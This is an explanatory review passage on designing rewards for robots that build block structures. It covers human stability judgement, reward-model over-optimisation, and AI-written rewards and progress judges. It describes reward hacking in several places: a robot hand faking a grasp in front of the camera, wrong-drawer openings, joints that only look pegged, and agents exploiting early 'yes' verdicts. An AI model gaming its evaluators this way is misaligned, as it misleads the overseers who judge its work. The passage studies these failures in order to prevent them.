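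The hours of human work vary enormously between studies. At 200 frames a minute, Cabi and colleagues' 1,201 stacking sketches would have taken about 20 hours. Rahtz and colleagues spent ten hours on all their sketches and found that performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, but the learned simulator had already taken 160 hours. If Abramson and colleagues' tower episodes lasted the usual five minutes, they add up to about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the time spent marking them.

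Nie and colleagues spent only about a minute per task marking events in five imperfect recordings to adapt their model to the real-robot tasks. The model had already trained on about 20,000 hours of video and tens of thousands of labelled robot recordings.

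## Can people tell by looking whether a structure is sound?

Comparisons, sketches and progress marks all rely on people recognising good work when they see it. For a structure, this includes judging from a picture or short video whether it will stay up. Psychologists have tested this ability using towers of blocks.

### Ten blocks in a tower

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, had 13 people judge 60 computer-generated towers six times each. Each tower was made of ten randomly stacked blocks. People rated from 1 to 7 whether the tower would fall, then watched a physics simulation of gravity acting on it.

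When the researchers converted the ratings into yes-or-no answers, 66% matched the simulation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Practice didn't help, even though people saw the right answer after every tower. Another ten people, who never saw the outcomes, gave nearly the same average ratings.

Battaglia and colleagues propose that people make these judgements by running a rough physics simulation in their heads. Because people can't see exactly where every block is, they simulate several slightly different versions of the tower and average the results. To test this, the researchers shifted each block at random by a typical distance of 20% of its shorter side, added forces about as strong as a light tap, and ran a physics engine many times. The average share of blocks that fell correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. Without the shifts and added forces, the correlation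 was only 0.64. The variation in people's answers suggested that each judgement used three to seven mental simulations.

One delicately balanced tower stood in the exact simulation, but people rated it among the most likely to fall. They were wrong by the standard of a settling test, but a builder would probably agree with them, because a light tap would bring the tower down. Human ratings therefore roughly reflect the stability margin, which a yes-or-no check does not measure. Battaglia and colleagues point out that everyday objects tend to be more clearly stable or unstable than these towers, so people should do better outside the laboratory.

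This sense of margin is too coarse for structures close to falling. In the earlier overhang example, 20% of a 4 cm cube's side is 8 mm. Suppose a person misjudges the position of each cube by that much, independently. The upper cube then falls in about 47% of mental runs if its centre is 1 mm inside the edge of its support, and in about 53% if its centre is 1 mm beyond the edge. With five runs, the person would classify either stack correctly only about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues' robot usually placed blocks with errors much smaller than 8 mm.

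### Missing blocks and forgotten cannonballs

A mental simulation should keep track of every block, since one missing block can change how a tower collapses. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, tested this with 100 people. Each question showed an unstable ten-block tower and four collapsed piles, and people had to pick the pile the tower would produce. The other three piles were impossible, for example because a block was missing or had changed shape.

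People answered 6.33 of the 14 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.5 for guessing, even though the tower stayed on screen throughout. Even when every wrong pile lacked three of the ten blocks, people chose correctly only 69% of the time. When the wrong piles had an extra block, the results were consistent with guessing. A judge who looks at a bridge before and after a test could similarly fail to notice that a counterweight is missing.

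People also make errors of logic about physical events. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed 60 people a ball falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. On average, people gave the ball a 37.4% chance of ending up on the grass, but for the same scenes they gave it a 44.7% chance of being hit by the cannonball and then ending up on the grass. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because the ball ends up on the grass in both cases and the second also requires a hit. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the same error in some other physical set-ups.

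Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people do simulate, but include only the objects that seem relevant. If the question doesn't mention the cannonball, they sometimes leave it out. Suppose the cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting, and the ball reaches the grass 80% of the time after a hit and 20% after a miss. The true chance of the ball reaching the grass is

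0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Someone who leaves out the cannonball will answer 0.2. If people leave it out half the time, their answers average 0.38, lower than the 0.48 they would give for a hit followed by a landing on the grass. Bass and colleagues fitted one number, the chance that a person includes the cannonball, and their model closely matched the answers of 60 new participants.

If this is right, the wording of a judge's form matters. Someone asked only whether a bridge will stand may not think about the cart that has to cross it. A form that names the cart, the piers and each joint should help, although these experiments didn't test that on structures.

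Memory adds another source of error when a judge watches one clip and then another. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed people a six-block tower for one second and asked them to rebuild it on screen. Of 56 unstable towers, 36 came out more stable than the original and only 9 less stable. With four-block towers, the numbers were 18 and 1. The researchers see this as a bias towards stability, but 46 of the 144 stable six-block towers came out less stable, so fewer towers were stable after rebuilding than before. Some of the effect may therefore be ordinary forgetting, which makes people remember an unusual tower as more typical. Either way, a judge may remember a shaky bridge as sounder than it was.

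Psychologists still disagree about how people make these judgements. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that simulation is at most a small part of the process, and *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that general rules could produce similar abilities. This disagreement matters less to a reward designer than the fact that many of the errors are systematic, because hiring more judges averages out random mistakes but not those that most people share.

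### What a clip doesn't show

Even a perfect observer can't see some faults. *When it all falls down* says that people infer from a scene whether touching objects are attached, and how heavy or slippery they are. Two glued blocks can look exactly like two blocks that merely touch, so someone judging the structure has to guess whether they are attached, and will probably assume whatever is usual for blocks of that kind.

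Christiano and colleagues faced a similar problem with forces. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large motor torques, but they removed this penalty because people can't see torques in a video, so their preferences wouldn't reflect it. That was reasonable for a simulated walking robot, but in a bridge, invisible forces determine whether a joint holds.

Slow failures are also hard to see in short clips. A deck that sags by 1 mm a minute moves about 0.03 mm in a two-second clip, and Christiano and colleagues' contractors took only three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips.

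### The hand in front of the camera

Training can exploit what a judge can't see, as it did with a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. According to Dharna and colleagues, people watched the hand from a single viewpoint and judged whether it was holding the object. A single camera gives only indirect clues to how far away things are, so a hand between the camera and a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a hand closed around the ball. The agent learned to put its hand there, and people judged that it was holding the ball.

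OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Its post says this addressed the problem but gives no success rates. The lines help only with illusions of depth.

OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but an agent can learn this behaviour without any concept of a camera or a person. Training reinforces whatever earns approval. Suppose a bridge needs two blocks pegged together, and a half-trained agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts to do this. It can also push the blocks together so that they look pegged, which works 80% of the time. If the judge gives a reward of 1 for each apparently good joint and notices a fraction c of the false ones, the expected rewards are

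real joint: 0.1

false joint: 0.8 × (1 − c)

Attempting the real joint has a higher expected reward than faking it only if the judge catches more than 87.5% of the false ones. An agent that could make the real joint 90% of the time would have no reason to fake it. But an agent that keeps earning approval for false joints gets little practice at making real ones.

Making something look right is sometimes no easier than getting it right. The backflip worked well as a task for human judges because the easiest way for the robot to look as if it is doing a backflip is to do one. The same is mostly true of a tower that has to stand in full view for a minute, but not of a joint hidden inside a wall.

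### When the predicted score keeps rising

The agent trains on a reward model's predictions of human judgements, so it can also exploit errors in those predictions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime where increasing the predicted reward decreases the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the person. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, other reward models learned from those comparisons, and policies then trained on the learned rewards. As training went on, the predicted score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

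R = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β means that the benefit disappears sooner. Setting the slope of this curve to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). By about 2.7 times that distance, the policy has lost everything it gained.

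A designer can also generate many answers without changing the policy and keep the one with the highest predicted score. The formula is then R = d(α − βd), and the gain falls to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

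More comparisons and larger reward models led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. These results come from language tasks, so a designer can't use them to decide how many pairs of bridges to label. Gao and colleagues also measured only how far a reward model can depart from the gold model, whose preferences they treated as the truth. Their results therefore don't show how wrong a judge can be about a bridge.

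Robotics researchers have found the same problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. *RARM* (2026) warns that models that estimate progress can give high rewards to "visually plausible but physically incorrect states".

### More successes and more mistakes

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice because real success rises too. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that evaluates videos of robots. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the arm on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and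 wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6.

They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on a corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

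The size of the effect on the real arm is uncertain. The gap in wrong-drawer attempts between Robometer and true completion could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

In tests before training, Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of pairs containing one success and one failure. Most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, so they were easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

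Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training also penalises departures from the starting policy:

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / λ)

Here, a share is the fraction of attempts with a given outcome, and a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour. Suppose 20% of an agent's first attempts are sound bridges that score 0.80, 20% are bridges with a false joint that score 0.75, and 60% are heaps that score 0.10. With λ = 0.5, the shares become 38%, 34% and 28%. The reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly and the share of sound bridges nearly doubles, but the share of bridges with a false joint also rises by about 70%.

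The formula suggests that designers can check for trouble before training by sorting the starting policy's attempts by outcome and seeing whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but didn't raise the share in the other two. The check was right in all nine studies they ran, but designers must know which kinds of failure to look for.

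One correction to Robometer alters the video before the model scores it. A program redraws each frame so that any object not named in the instruction appears in its original position, and opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. This wouldn't catch a false joint, because the fault is in the blocks the agent is supposed to use.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, instead compare each change the robot makes with the change their model expects from a successful attempt. They report less reward hacking, including on real robots. But the model can only compare what the camera records, so it would presumably also miss a hidden joint.

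### Giving judges more to go on

Several camera views would have exposed the hovering hand, and a judge who can rotate a structure on screen can look for gaps behind it. There is little direct evidence for this remedy, since OpenAI added its white lines to fix one case, not as a controlled test. No outside view shows how two blocks are joined or how hard they press together.

A judge who is allowed to push the structure or put a weight on it can find a weak joint. This may also make better use of people's abilities. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith, Battaglia and Vul in which people predicted where a pendulum's weight would go if someone cut the string. People often drew its path badly wrong, but they were much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch it. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* notes that people can stack dishes in elaborate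 arrangements but have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. This is only indirect evidence about judging bridges. A judge may also push in the wrong place, or too gently to expose a weak joint.

Judges can also see the results of standard tests. A program could load every bridge in the same way and show the judge the failure load and a video of the collapse. It would have to do this for each bridge, because the people in Battaglia and colleagues' experiment didn't get better at judging towers after seeing hundreds of outcomes. For slow failures such as sagging, it could simulate a long period and speed up the video, but only if the simulator models the process that causes the sagging. Test results also bring back the risk of simulator exploits. A judge watching the video would probably notice a toy car flying over the gap, but not a joint stronger than any real one.

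Fresh labels during training can correct errors in the reward model, as they did with the delusions in Cabi and colleagues' experiments, but only if the judge can see what is wrong. If judges approve false joints, more of their labels will reinforce that error in the reward model.

Experts should know which joints to ask about and which loads matter. OpenAI's post says the method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, which is a reason to choose evaluators who understand the task. However, *Broken Physics* notes that earlier researchers found the same logical error, in questions about people and events, even among doctoral students in decision science. The online experiments with towers and cannonballs recruited members of the public, so they don't show how much better a structural engineer would do. Engineers normally ask for drawings, calculations and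 load tests before approving a bridge, rather than judging it by eye. An engineer who gets only a two-second clip still can't see whether the blocks are pegged together.

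## Can an AI model write the reward or judge the progress instead?

Collecting human judgements for each new task takes a lot of work. Cabi and colleagues used 1,201 sketches to teach a robot to stack one block on another. Researchers have therefore tried two ways of using AI models instead. A language model can write the reward function as code, train an agent on it, and revise the code based on the results. Or a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, can estimate the robot's progress from footage.

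### Writing the reward as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the trial and error that most designers do by hand. It gives the language model GPT-4 a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated world, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward could use, such as the position of a fingertip.

GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the program trains an agent on each. It scores the trained agents with a separate measure of success, F, and keeps the reward function that produced the highest-scoring agent. GPT-4 then receives that function, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. For example, if a term for lifting a block stayed at zero, GPT-4 can enlarge or replace it. Without these summaries, average scores on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Each search tries 80 reward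 functions over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

They tested the program on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including walking robots and pairs of robot hands. They report that its rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks. In their detailed results, its rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so they seem to have counted ties as wins. The program also chose its rewards using the same measure as the comparison, which the experts may not have done.

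Starting the search from an expert's reward worked better than either the expert's reward or the search alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

### The loop still needs a measure of success

The search looks for the reward function R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that an agent learns from R. F can be sparse, because no agent trains on it directly. For the five-block bridge, a designer could set F to the fraction of test runs in which a toy car gets across, and leave the shaped reward to the language model. The search would discard a reward that led to heaps. It would also discard one with Popov and colleagues' misplaced reference point if the agents trained on it flipped bricks instead of stacking them.

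The search has no such check for errors in F. If F is 1 whenever something spans the gap, the search can select a reward that produces a rough pile. If F counts cars that reach the far ledge, the search will favour a reward that teaches an agent to fling the car across by exploiting the simulator. And if none of the first 16 agents gets a car across, F is zero for all of them and the search has no basis for choosing between their rewards. Eureka therefore automates the shaping, but the designer still has to specify the goal.

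Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the summaries of training with comments from people. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward. When 20 people compared videos, 15 preferred this humanoid to the one from the original search. It ran about a quarter slower but was more stable, which the speed measure didn't capture.

### Letting a model watch the results

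*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system in which a vision-language model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of each agent to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains the scores. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

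In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target with its hands. It learned to lean on the package with its torso instead. The package still arrived, so the success rate was already 100%. GPT-5's report noted that the hands were barely touching the package, and the revised code multiplied the reward for moving it by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

which is zero unless both hands are touching. Over several rounds, a rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. With Eureka's rewards, the humanoid threw the package, and the rating was 0.28.

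| Method | Tabletop tasks: match with instruction | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: match with instruction | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Watching the videos made little difference on the 12 tabletop tasks but a large difference on the four humanoid tasks, which take longer and can be done wrong in more ways. However, GPT-4.1 rated how well the behaviour matched the instruction, and another OpenAI model chose the rewards, so a fault that both overlook would not lower the rating.

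### When people check the scores

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind under the same training budget. Only four of the 30 refinements the researchers tested clearly helped. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. That would be a problem for the leaning tower in *BuilderBench*, where the reward needs a new term for the scaffold.

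Two of the researchers then watched videos and rated whether each agent had done its task, and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their ratings of completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot cares for a patient, and 0.26 for humanoids. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling scored above 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts that the researchers wrote, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well.

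A policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well too, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A video doesn't show force, so a vision-language model would have as much trouble noticing this as a person watching it would. The researchers recommend giving the model the measurements it needs. For a bridge in a simulator, these could include the contact forces at each joint.

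The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper. But while checking, they found that the automatic judge, a vision-language model, had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

### How a progress model gets its labels

A progress model, which estimates from images or video how much of a task is done, can guide the search for reward code or supply the agent's reward directly. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models. Some researchers use an existing vision-language model without further training, while others train a model on recordings labeled with progress at each moment. People may label the recordings by hand, or label a few points and let a program fill in the rest. Fully automatic labels mostly come from elapsed time.

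Suppose one robot builds the five-block bridge at a steady 10 seconds per block. Another works at the same pace but fumbles the second block for an extra 50 seconds, so it takes 100 seconds. Three ways of labelling recordings of these builds give the same values for the steady one but different values for the slow one.

| Blocks in place | Steady recording, all three methods | Slow recording, elapsed time | Slow recording, equal stages | Slow recording, ProcVLM's formula |
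|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 40% | 47% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 82% |

Labeling progress by elapsed time gives the same two-block structure 40% in one recording and 70% in the other. The label also keeps rising through stalls and setbacks, which is the problem that Nie and colleagues' event labels address.

Stage labels avoid the first problem by giving each subtask a fixed share of the total. The last column uses a compromise from Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*. They had large vision-language models divide about 400,000 robot recordings into subtasks. Each subtask then gets a weight of

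w = K × (subtask's duration / total duration), kept between 0.75 and 1.25

where K is the number of subtasks. The limits stop one slow subtask from taking over the scale. Within a subtask, the label rises in proportion to how much the picture changes, so it barely moves while the robot stands still.

The amount of change in the picture can't be negative, though, so these labels never decrease. If a block falls off the bridge, the picture changes a lot, and the formula counts that change as progress.

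### Labels that can fall

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) published 3,156 recordings of a robot turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles, with every stage and error marked. Mistakes such as dropping a bottle occur in 263 recordings, but all 3,156 end in success. The progress label falls during a mistake, then rises again towards the end of the stage.

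Their progress model, REMORA, also handles scenes that look alike at different stages of a task. For example, a gripper holding a spare block beside a half-built bridge may be about to put in a temporary support, at 20% progress, or may have just taken the support out, at 80%. A model that averages the possibilities predicts 50%, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames, predicts a probability for each level of progress, and chooses the likely level closest to its previous estimate.

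On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes, this last step reduced the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier model called SARM, trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 points and was slightly better at putting moments in order. REMORA's advantage was larger on parcels, with an error of 1.1 points against SARM's 1.8, but only one of those 196 test recordings contains a mistake. The researchers tested only the models' accuracy and didn't train a policy using either one.

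Their labelling rule works better for a dropped bottle than for a collapsed bridge. During an error, the label can't fall faster than it was rising before. If the label for a bridge had been rising by 1 point a second and the bridge collapses in two seconds, the label falls by at most 2 points, even if nothing is left standing.

### Assembly tasks with up to 18 steps

Grana, Cao and colleagues' general-purpose progress model for robots, reads a list of subtasks, picks the one that is unfinished and estimates how much of it is done. Its overall estimate is

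P = (k + p) / K

where k is the number of subtasks before the current one, p the progress on the current one, and K the total.

Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to five assembly tasks with 15 labelled attempts each. Its typical error on new attempts was 0.16 of a subtask for an electric circuit with up to 3 subtasks, 0.39 for a toy car with up to 10, and 0.26 for the longest task, a car with up to 18. These errors were 16% to 32% lower than the best alternative's on each task.

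One alternative was to have GPT-6 estimate progress without any labelled attempts. On the 10-step car, its error was 1.58 subtasks when it estimated progress directly. The error fell to 0.52 when it first identified the current subtask, as Grana does, but was still 1.81 on the 18-step car.

GPT-6 was also far too slow to reward an agent at every step. It took about 42 seconds per estimate, compared with about 0.16 seconds for Grana. Scoring one recording of less than six minutes, at one frame per second, cost about $38 and would have taken nearly four hours if the estimates were run one after another. RDA avoids the problem by having GPT-5 watch only a few videos for each reward function, while the code it wrote rewards the agent at every step.

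### One demonstration as a yardstick

*RARM* describes a progress model that needs only one successful recording of the task and no progress labels. The model compares the agent's last few frames with every short clip in this reference recording and finds the closest match. If the match is good enough and lies further along the recording than any earlier match, the agent gets a reward of 1, and otherwise it gets 0. The model still measures progress by elapsed time, but only within the reference, so the agent can work at its own pace.

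For a bridge, this would reward the agent for putting in a temporary support if the recorded demonstration included one. The agent couldn't collect extra reward by removing and replacing a block, because repeated progress earns nothing. But a sound bridge of a different design would probably match the demonstration poorly and earn little, so using a single demonstration makes a functional task much more like a blueprint task.

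### Better estimates and better policies

Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate progress model can still be too slow or noisy to use for training. The next table therefore covers only the trained policies.

| Progress model | Task | Result with the model | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
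| ProcVLM | Stacking bowls, after 5,000 training steps | 62.5% | 37.5%, ordinary imitation |
| ProcVLM | Stacking bowls, after 10,000 steps | 83.3% | 70.8%, ordinary imitation |
| Grana | Inserting a star | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20, best other reward |
| Grana | Moving tubes to a rack | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12, best other reward |
| Grana | Assembling an airplane, second round | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12, ordinary imitation |
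| Grana | Assembling a car, second round | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12, ordinary imitation |
| RARM | Picking up an eraser, after 30 practice attempts | 17 of 30 | 9 of 30, reward for success only |
| RARM | Handing over an object, after 30 practice attempts | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30, reward for success only |

The figures for bowls are "soft success" scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. All the differences favour the progress models, but with 12 trials, a gap of three could easily be luck. Over both rounds of training on the airplane and the car, the policies trained with Grana succeeded in 31 of 48 trials, against 21 of 48 for ordinary imitation. This is reasonable evidence that training with Grana helps, but it doesn't establish by how much.

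The policies trained with ProcVLM and Grana in this table learned from fixed sets of recordings. On the assembly tasks, the policy imitated recorded actions and gave more weight to those that raised the predicted progress. *Large Reward Models* (2026) similarly uses progress scores to choose which of 60 recorded attempts per task a robot should imitate. One of its four tasks is to stack a can on a cube. A policy that learns this way has few chances to discover behaviour that the model overrates, because it never tries anything new during training. RARM's agents learned by trial and error, which is a harder test.

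A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Cao and colleagues found that, among four reward models, those with lower errors led to equal or better policies on two tasks. Feng and colleagues' results were less consistent. On unfamiliar tasks, ProcVLM and a rival, RoboDopamine, put moments in order about equally well, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.72, while Robometer's correlation was 0.53. They then adapted all three models to a simulated task of moving a can beside a pot, and trained policies on their rewards. ProcVLM led to the best policy and Robometer to the second best, while the policies trained on RoboDopamine barely improved.

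### How agents exploit AI judges

Agents do exploit these models, as Luo and colleagues showed with the wrong drawer and the wrong cube. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the agent that never finished assembling a nut trained on yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model that often output "yes" too early.

Frequent checks make a model's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a model judging whether a task is finished wrongly answers yes in 2% of checks on unfinished work, and its errors are independent. In a failed attempt with 100 checks, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real errors aren't independent, which makes them more harmful during training because an agent can learn to return to positions that produce them.

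*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave a robot 5 out of 5 for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey above it. In another recording, the robot opened a drawer and got only 2 out of 5. The first error is a bad sign for construction, because an agent in *BuilderBench* also got credit for placing a cube when it was only holding the cube in mid-air.

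*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same recording when the instruction is paraphrased.

RARM's requirement of a good match reduces false rewards but doesn't eliminate them. Its developers compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, using the same rule to convert each model's estimates into rewards. With four other models, the failed attempt received 82% to 97% as much reward as the successful one. With RARM it received 50% as much, and with RARM minus the match requirement it received 189% as much.

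This evidence comes from experiments with drawers, nuts, cloth and simple stacking. None had an agent build a free-standing structure for an AI judge and then tested whether the structure held a load. An agent might well learn to make false joints to satisfy an AI judge, as it might with a human one, but nobody seems to have checked.

### A judge, a simulator and a robot

An AI judge has less to get wrong if other tests check the physics. *Blox-Net* (Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues, 2024) divides the work this way in a system that designs and builds small block models of things such as a giraffe. The system doesn't use reinforcement learning, but its tests could serve as parts of a reward.

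GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, proposes ten designs from a fixed set of blocks. A simulator drops the blocks into place one by one. If a block moves, GPT-4o gets pictures and a description of the problem, and has up to two rounds to fix it. GPT-4o then rates how much each design looks like the requested object, and the best stable designs compete in pairs until one is left.

Next, the simulator tests each block of the winning design at points on circles around its planned position. If the block would fall or hit something at any of these points, the program moves it to the average of the points that work and tests again. This adds a stability margin. If the circles had radii of up to 5 mm, the overhanging cube from the earlier example, which had 1 mm to spare, would move inwards until it had close to 5 mm.

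Finally, a robot arm builds the design, then tips the blocks back into a tray so it can build the design again. In ten trials on each of six designs, the robot placed 99.2% of the blocks correctly. People stepped in only to sort out blocks during the resets.

The test of appearance is weaker. GPT-4o looked at each of 200 designs and picked the right name out of five 63.5% of the time and out of twenty 41.5% of the time, compared with 20% and 5% for guessing. But GPT-4o had also made the designs and chosen the winners, so the result may partly reflect its own way of depicting objects such as a giraffe in blocks.

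Dividing the work prevents a design's appearance from making up for instability, and the judge doesn't have to estimate stability. This division still leaves function untested. For the request "bridge", an example from Goldberg and colleagues, their system would check that the result looks like a bridge and that a robot can build it. Someone would have to add a test with a toy car to find out whether one could cross.

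### What human labels are still needed for

People still have to say what counts as success. In Eureka, a person writes the fitness function F. RDA needs an instruction that mentions the hands if the hands matter, and Grana needs a list of subtasks in the preferred order. If the list for a bridge leaves out the temporary support, the model has no step to credit when the robot puts one in.

New tasks also need some examples, although far fewer than before. Marking 15 four-minute attempts takes about an hour and a half at the annotation speed Cao and colleagues measured. Feng and colleagues marked only two demonstrations by hand for each of their simulated tasks.

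Human labels may be most valuable when they test the AI judge. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that occasional human checks can miss systematic labelling errors, so a random sample isn't enough. A designer would want examples of failures that look like success, such as a block the gripper is still holding or a bridge with a joint that only looks pegged. These examples should come from the agent being trained.

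People are also the only source of preferences that no one has written down, but they don't always agree. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a task was complete but only 0.54 on whether the agent had done it naturally.
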